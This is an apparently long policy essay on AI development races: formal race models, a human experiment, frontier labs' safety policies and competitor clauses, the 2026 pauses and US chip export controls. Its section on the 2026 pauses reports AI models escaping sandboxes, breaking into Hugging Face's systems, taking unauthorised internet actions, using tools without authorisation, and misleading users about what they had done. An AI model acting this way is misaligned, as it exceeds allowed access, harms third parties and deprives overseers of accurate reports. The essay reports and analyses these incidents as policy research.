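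Askell and colleagues suggest that companies could improve these conditions by correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on research problems, opening more of their work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. Correcting misconceptions is especially important with foreign rivals, because a company that wrongly believes a competitor is about to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

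Governments might also trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a deal in which a leading state shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the deal works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. It would also be hard to reconcile with the current American policy of keeping technology from China.

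### Luck

In the original race model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They model two states whose chances of winning depend on the difference d between their scores. A state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time. If m is 10, it wins about 73% of the time, and as m grows without limit the model becomes the original one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a larger chance of winning.

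Because of luck, even a state that is comfortably ahead can lose, and it can lower its rival's chance of winning by cutting safety. How much it gains from doing so depends on its own enmity, or how badly it would mind losing, so the leader's enmity also matters. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the paper's payoff formula implies a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1, where e is enmity. If m is 10 and enmity is 0.2, both take full precautions. If enmity is 1, both choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%, even though the two races differ only in who is competing.

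This version fits American executives' statements about China better than the original. If Anthropic's leaders would mind losing to DeepSeek much more than losing to OpenAI, they have a reason to hurry even when DeepSeek is unlikely to win. This version also makes it less clear which rival is binding, because every rival with some chance of winning adds some pressure. Slowing a foreign rival that is far behind could therefore help a little, even while a domestic rival is closer.

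### What rivals know about each other

Both models include a case where the teams know the gap between them, whereas real developers can only estimate it. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster is lower when teams know less. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if everyone knows everything. A team with no information has to plan for an average rival, but if it learns that its rival is close behind, it has a reason to cut its precautions.

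Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion when luck plays a larger part. A developer that learns its rival's capability may find that the rival is far behind, which eases the pressure on both sides, or that it is close, which leads both to cut corners on safety. The researchers find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Publishing good estimates of the gap with Chinese developers would then usually make the race safer than if each side knew only its own strength.

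A leader can also be wrong about the gap. If the foreign follower in the earlier example is 0.3 behind but the leader believes it is 0.15 behind, the leader will choose a safety of 0.15 when the actual gap allowed 0.3. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example. The United States pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help if he had known Germany would fail.

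### Laggards that gamble

In the original model, a wider gap is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds exceptions by modelling a race that unfolds over time. In each period, each of two states can wait and learn more about a dangerous technology, deploy a cautious version, or deploy a more powerful version that it understands less well. A state that deploys the powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

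In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A laggard that is both very hostile and fairly capable uses it while still behind, because it would probably lose a careful race. If it catches up, the risk falls because it no longer needs the dangerous technology to compete.

Stafford and colleagues compare how Britain and Russia might respond if the United States were developing a new weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, whereas Russia might. Most factors in their model can raise or lower the risk, but greater enmity never lowers it.

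This complicates the case for slowing a hostile foreign rival. If the rival is level with the leader, pushing it slightly behind could make it reckless, while pushing it so far behind that it has no realistic chance of winning would make it safer. China's developers are a few months behind, which could be close enough to make them reckless if they are hostile enough. But the model concerns states seeking a military advantage, and a company that is a few months behind can usually keep selling a cheaper product without taking such risks.

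### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing against one other. The game builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development.

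In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced their company one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe, 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

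Unsafe choices increased the winner's chance of a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90%. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of averages is clear.) Players' general willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

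The findings about competition come from analyses the researchers devised after these predictions failed. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair a different overall tendency to choose Unsafe, the estimated effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

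The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. "Falling behind" therefore drives unsafe choices only in some situations, and perhaps not strongly.

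Several features of the game limit how far these results apply to companies. Every opponent was an anonymous stranger, so the experiment measures the effects of a rival's position and behaviour, but not of its nationality or any hostility between the players. Only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Every player faced a rival under the same rules, so there is no group without a rival for comparison. Unsafe also paid more in every round, which gave players a reason to choose it even if they weren't worried about losing.

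Players also saw exactly what their opponent had chosen. OpenAI can see when Anthropic releases a model but usually can't see how long Anthropic spent testing it, so if companies copy each other's carelessness, they are probably copying what they imagine their rivals are doing. Players also risked a few pounds over about 20 minutes, while a company has staff who can object, customers who can leave and lawyers who worry about being sued.

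Language models are not a good substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier models, extended it to more than two companies, and reported that the models followed more extreme and less varied strategies than people did.

### Races without a finish line

In the race models, the contest also ends once one team wins. Askell and colleagues doubted this assumption in 2019 because AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but nobody finishes. They added that coming second is sometimes better, since the follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. The lead has changed hands often since then, which looks more like a perpetual race, although a developer could still gain a decisive advantage later.

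*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two profit-seeking firms. Each firm can change its speed at any time, and its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when two firms both race at full speed, and by 5% when both slow down to keep pace with safety. If the firms start level, both would be better off pacing if racing carried the equivalent of a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year, but they might still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and pace when it is high, and that either outcome can sustain itself when the risk is in between. In that middle range, each firm's best choice depends on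 what it expects the other to do, so trust could decide the outcome.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, and firms that can't observe each other well end up in a war of attrition. American developers would probably find it harder to monitor a Chinese company than one another. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think their model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

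Developers can race fiercely even without a hostile rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models only American companies, which compete for a commercial prize during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Arriving first helps a company but doesn't guarantee it the prize. In the model, a company that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins 55% of the time.

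In Gan's model, when three companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Each company speeds up because it keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If one rule set the same research effort for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. With only two companies racing, it would last about 28 months and the risk would be 53%. Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk to 12%, so most of the danger in the model comes from commercial competition.

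Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the racing companies would match it, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model shows that domestic rivals alone can produce a dangerous race, even if they bear each other no ill will, but it can't be used to estimate how much a Chinese competitor would add to the danger.

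### When safety doesn't cost speed

All of these conclusions hold only if precautions slow a developer down or divert its effort. A company that gives outside testers three months with a finished model before releasing it, for example, loses three months of sales. But some precautions may also help a developer commercially. Training on human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and later helped to turn language models into usable chatbots. Similarly, a coding agent is easier to sell if it doesn't delete customers' files.

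According to Askell and colleagues, customers will pay more for safe products if they prefer them and can tell which ones are safe. A company that harms its customers may also lose its reputation, face lawsuits or provoke regulation. But customers usually can't judge the safety of a complex AI model, and they have little reason to pay for precautions that protect other people. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it gains almost nothing if the model also refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

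Detection can make carelessness unprofitable too. In *To regulate or not*, a careless company may be caught, in which case it earns nothing from its product that round. With the payoffs from the later experiment, a company facing a careful rival would earn more that round by being careless unless the chance of detection was above 58%. This ignores the final prize, which would make carelessness more tempting.

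The original race model can represent precautions that slow developers down less if we make one small change, which Armstrong and colleagues don't make. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, a follower has to cut its own safety by twice as much to overcome the same gap, and the leader's limit doubles to 2Δ/e. In the example with a near domestic rival and a hostile foreign one, this raises the highest sustainable safety from 0.3 to 0.6, while doubling the foreign developer's gap raised it only to 0.5. Precautions that slow developers down less have a larger effect because they relax the limits set by both rivals.

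Companies may offset part of that gain by going faster. Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because it encourages states to deploy more dangerous versions. Gan finds a milder effect among companies. When he makes all three companies use 25% of their computing power for safety, up from 5%, they also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%.

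## What do safety policies promise when rivals do not hold back?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that allows them to take fewer precautions if their competitors do. The clauses about competitors do not distinguish domestic rivals from foreign ones, and each company decides when its own clauses apply. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in the summer of 2026, both cited incidents involving their own models.

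A safety policy lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it plans to have in place before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. A developer can rewrite its policy at any time, so the wording is better evidence of what the company expects to do than of what it will have to do.

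### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, begins with a collective action problem, in which the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The same sentence appears in February's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

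Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For some dangers, the two are close. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic expects to do what it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its plans for itself differ most for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's own chief executive couldn't misuse it, and that it hasn't acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour, and publish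 the results. It says it can't guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

Foreign states matter most in the recommendations on model theft. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends roughly Security Level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. The exact level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If an American law created such a regime for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they would not have to treat one another as threats, and foreign states would be the main attackers left to plan for.

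But Anthropic doesn't promise that level of security. Its firm commitment is to maintain its existing protections, called ASL-3. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covers theft by employees whom a state has recruited or coerced, arguing that the dangers ASL-3 addresses don't depend much on insider theft. Anthropic's firmest security promise is therefore much weaker than its warnings to Congress about China might suggest. Part of the reason is practical. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says that the next level up, Security Level 5, isn't currently possible.

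### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

An appendix to the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
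| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

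Only the first two can force a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress is running at double its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, if a normal year of progress multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

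Anthropic had apparently not reached this threshold by the summer of 2026. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company's August 2026 Risk Report put its progress below a doubling, although the report showed its models improving faster and faster. So the two commitments to delay have probably never applied.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay covers the situation that seems most likely, in which Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless competitor is level with it. They don't apply because Anthropic would not be in the lead and its competitors would not all have strong safety measures. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it has not committed to doing so.

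The policy doesn't say whether a Chinese developer counts as a competitor, or how long "soon" is. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model, expects OpenAI to have one in two months, and expects a Chinese developer to have one in eight. If "soon" means within three months, OpenAI is close enough to release Anthropic from the commitment that applies when it leads. If OpenAI's safeguards are strong, Anthropic must match them, however long that takes. After five months, though, the Chinese developer is only three months away, so it too will "soon" have such a model. If it counts as a competitor and its safeguards are weak, Anthropic no longer has to wait.

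On this reading, whether Anthropic has to delay at first depends on the domestic rival, and the foreign rival limits how long the obligation can last. That limit would disappear if Anthropic decided that Chinese developers were not relevant competitors, and it would apply immediately if "soon" meant a year.

The evidence required makes a delay even less likely. The appendix requires Anthropic to wait only if it has "clear" evidence that nobody is close behind it, or "strong" evidence that every competitor near the threshold is careful. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario it is in. Companies hide their unreleased models, and Chinese companies' internal safeguards are particularly hard for an American company to check.

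Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement about risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review, and Anthropic must arrange one if it publishes a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. METR, an outside evaluator, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. This conclusion did not oblige Anthropic to change anything.

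### The marginal risk argument

A developer makes a marginal risk argument when it says that its model adds little danger because other developers' models would create the same danger anyway. Anthropic allows itself to use this argument but attaches conditions. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish four more things:

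- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what good it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk, though he thinks the Trust should have asked for an outside review.

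The argument can be correct for each company and still lead to a result none of them wants. Suppose five companies each have a model that could teach a terrorist group to make a biological weapon, and there is a 10% chance that some group uses one of them to cause a catastrophe. A company that withdraws its model barely reduces that chance, because a group could use one of the other four. All five can therefore truthfully say that their marginal risk is close to zero, even though the total risk would almost disappear if they all added effective safeguards.

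The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, because a rival's dangerous model doesn't make a company's own any safer. If each of five companies has a 2% chance of losing control of its own system, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 9.6%. With four companies it would be 7.8%, so the fifth adds 1.8 percentage points, nearly its full 2%.

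Anthropic's definition makes the comparison with risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. Whether a rival's risk is unavoidable depends partly on where the rival is. Congress could require OpenAI and Google to adopt a safeguard, but not DeepSeek, so a Chinese model is a better basis for the argument. But the best Chinese models are months behind, so when an American company releases a new frontier model, there is usually no Chinese model with the same abilities. In that case, the only rivals that could already be posing the same risk are American, and American law could reduce their risk more easily than a Chinese rival's.

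A company's own release can also affect what its rivals do. If OpenAI releases a model earlier because Anthropic released one, Anthropic's calculation should include some of the risk from OpenAI's model. Anthropic's definition allows this, since a risk that Anthropic helped cause was not unavoidable, but the four disclosures don't explicitly cover it.

### OpenAI's clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of danger. A model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must have them during development.

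If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" this and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

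The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would limit a company competing with Anthropic, but it hardly limits one whose rival has released an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. Most strong open-weight models are Chinese, so foreign rivals could justify a larger reduction in protection than domestic ones, even though the clause treats them alike.

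This could already matter for hacking. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matches the hacking ability of a Claude model from that month. So GLM-5.2 may be at or near OpenAI's High level, although the comparison is indirect and only OpenAI applies that standard. OpenAI's two long posts about its Astra model that summer describe stronger cyber safeguards and do not mention weakening any because of a rival.

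OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary release reviews, which don't require a public announcement. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, assesses whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments" among other factors. It looks at other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and at public evidence of their safeguards. A weakly protected rival model could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI using its marginal risk clause. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

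OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, using the existing thresholds. By then it had added many safeguards that the framework didn't specify, but it hadn't said whether it would keep the marginal risk clause.

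### Other promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made its oldest promise about rivals: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge both the chance of success and the project's values. The Charter doesn't exclude foreign projects, but OpenAI has warned the White House about the Chinese Communist Party, so it seems very unlikely to decide that a Chinese state project qualifies.

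The promise may also be out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had already reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, nobody else can get there first. Even if he is wrong, several American companies are close enough to one another that each could claim to be the project the others should help.

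Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't name those organisations or say how many would have to do so.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as the spread of a new biological weapon. Whether a model does so depends on what people can already do with other tools. If a Chinese open-weight model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on fixed numbers. For example, its models must answer fewer than one in 20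 forbidden questions, whatever rivals release.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic made a simpler promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment.

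Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Karnofsky defended the change in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

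Some of that incentive remains, because declaring a model "highly capable" could force Anthropic to delay when it is in the lead or when its competitors are careful.

The old promise also had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was heading recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then try to persuade the American government to regulate the danger.

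The rival described in these exceptions changed from a bad actor to an ordinary competitor. The 2023 policy referred to a "clearly bad actor," which could have meant a hostile state. By the second version, a careless American company was enough to trigger the exception, and the proposed remedy was American regulation, which works best on companies in the United States. In 2026, Anthropic stopped treating careless competition as an exception and built the policy around it.

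Williams and Freund also describe a change in the level of safeguards Anthropic starts from. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches might lead to the same decisions. But Anthropic often can't tell what its competitors are doing. The old policy then required it to keep its stronger safeguards, while the new one doesn't require it to add them.

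Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding and had never corrected them. Williams and Freund also worry that publishing a report of unacceptable risk and then releasing the model would not warn the public the way a pause would have, and that other companies might weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. They argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it thinks collective action is the problem. Karnofsky says sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely," but that could depend partly on how hard companies like Anthropic lobby.

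Even so, they came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. They doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. Their case depends heavily on the assumption that no company would pause by itself, but one did within six months, at least briefly.

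### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

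By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and said it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

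On 14 August, Anthropic published its 186-page Risk Report and revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic initially said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

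Anthropic then paused some work as well. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

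OpenAI's second stoppage followed another escape on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During that stoppage it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within its permissions, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). The model had tried to use a tool without proper authorisation, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI may still use the underlying model as a basis for further training.

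Neither of OpenAI's two summer posts cites a rival's behaviour as a reason for slowing down or restarting. Its leaders came closest when Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI felt an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again attributed the pauses and the shelved model to the company's own safety standards.

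OpenAI could have tried to use its marginal risk clause to avoid its commitment, if it could have shown that Anthropic's models posed similar dangers with weaker safeguards. That argument would not have addressed the problem well, since OpenAI was worried largely about losing control of its own models. But the episode counts against the assumption that a developer will keep a promise to slow down only if its competitors do the same. The framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, whatever other companies did, and OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

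OpenAI's two pauses don't count very heavily, because they were short and partial. They lasted about two weeks and 11 days, while the typical record-holding model has kept its place for about seven weeks, so a company can pause for two weeks without losing much ground. OpenAI's own staff also decided when the safeguards were good enough to start again. And OpenAI would have had to fix its security after the Hugging Face attack even without a framework, since a company whose agents break into other businesses faces lawsuits and angry customers.

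Competition may even have encouraged the pause. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for researchers, so it has a reason to look careful. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several people responsible for safety had already left, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Freedman also thought market pressure would help determine how long the effort lasted.

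OpenAI's rivals kept working while it was paused, but they don't seem to have gained much from it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably set OpenAI back more than the pause did. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, while OpenAI had no new flagship until GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1. Google and Anthropic must have started on those models well before OpenAI's announcement, so their launches aren't evidence that either company sped up to take advantage.

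## Do restrictions on China change the pace of American developers?

Restrictions on China could let American developers slow down, by widening their lead, or help them go faster, by leaving more chips for American buyers. The best-documented case of an export control changing an American release came in June 2026, when the US government used one to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks. The government gave a security flaw, rather than China, as its reason.

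### The rules since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. It strengthened the chip controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed just within the limits. The 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic noticed early on that developers could work around this weakness when training models. The government banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which is unsuitable for training but good at running finished models.

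| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Washington bans the H800 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would cap chip exports to most countries but never takes effect in practice |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20 |
| Mid-2025 | Washington clears the H20 for China again |
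| September 2025 | Anthropic stops serving majority Chinese-owned companies |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts reviewing H200 exports case by case |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access to chips abroad, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips but can still train large models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the Commerce Department's conditions for selling it to China. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought, exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers, and every chip had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff.

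Few H200 chips reached mainland China. In February Nvidia had a licence to export a small number but had earned no revenue from them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters figures showing that in November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports.

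Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the previous quarter. For much of 2026, then, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s from Chinese developers, although Washington still blocked anything newer.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that American rules covered the sale of a chip but not its remote use, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their main models in South-East Asian data centres. In early 2025 Amodei considered rented chips a less urgent problem than exported ones, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer instantly. By May 2026 Anthropic was calling rented chips one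 of the main loopholes in the controls.

In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule to close this loophole. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very low for a frontier developer. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly had about 50,000 chips by early 2025.

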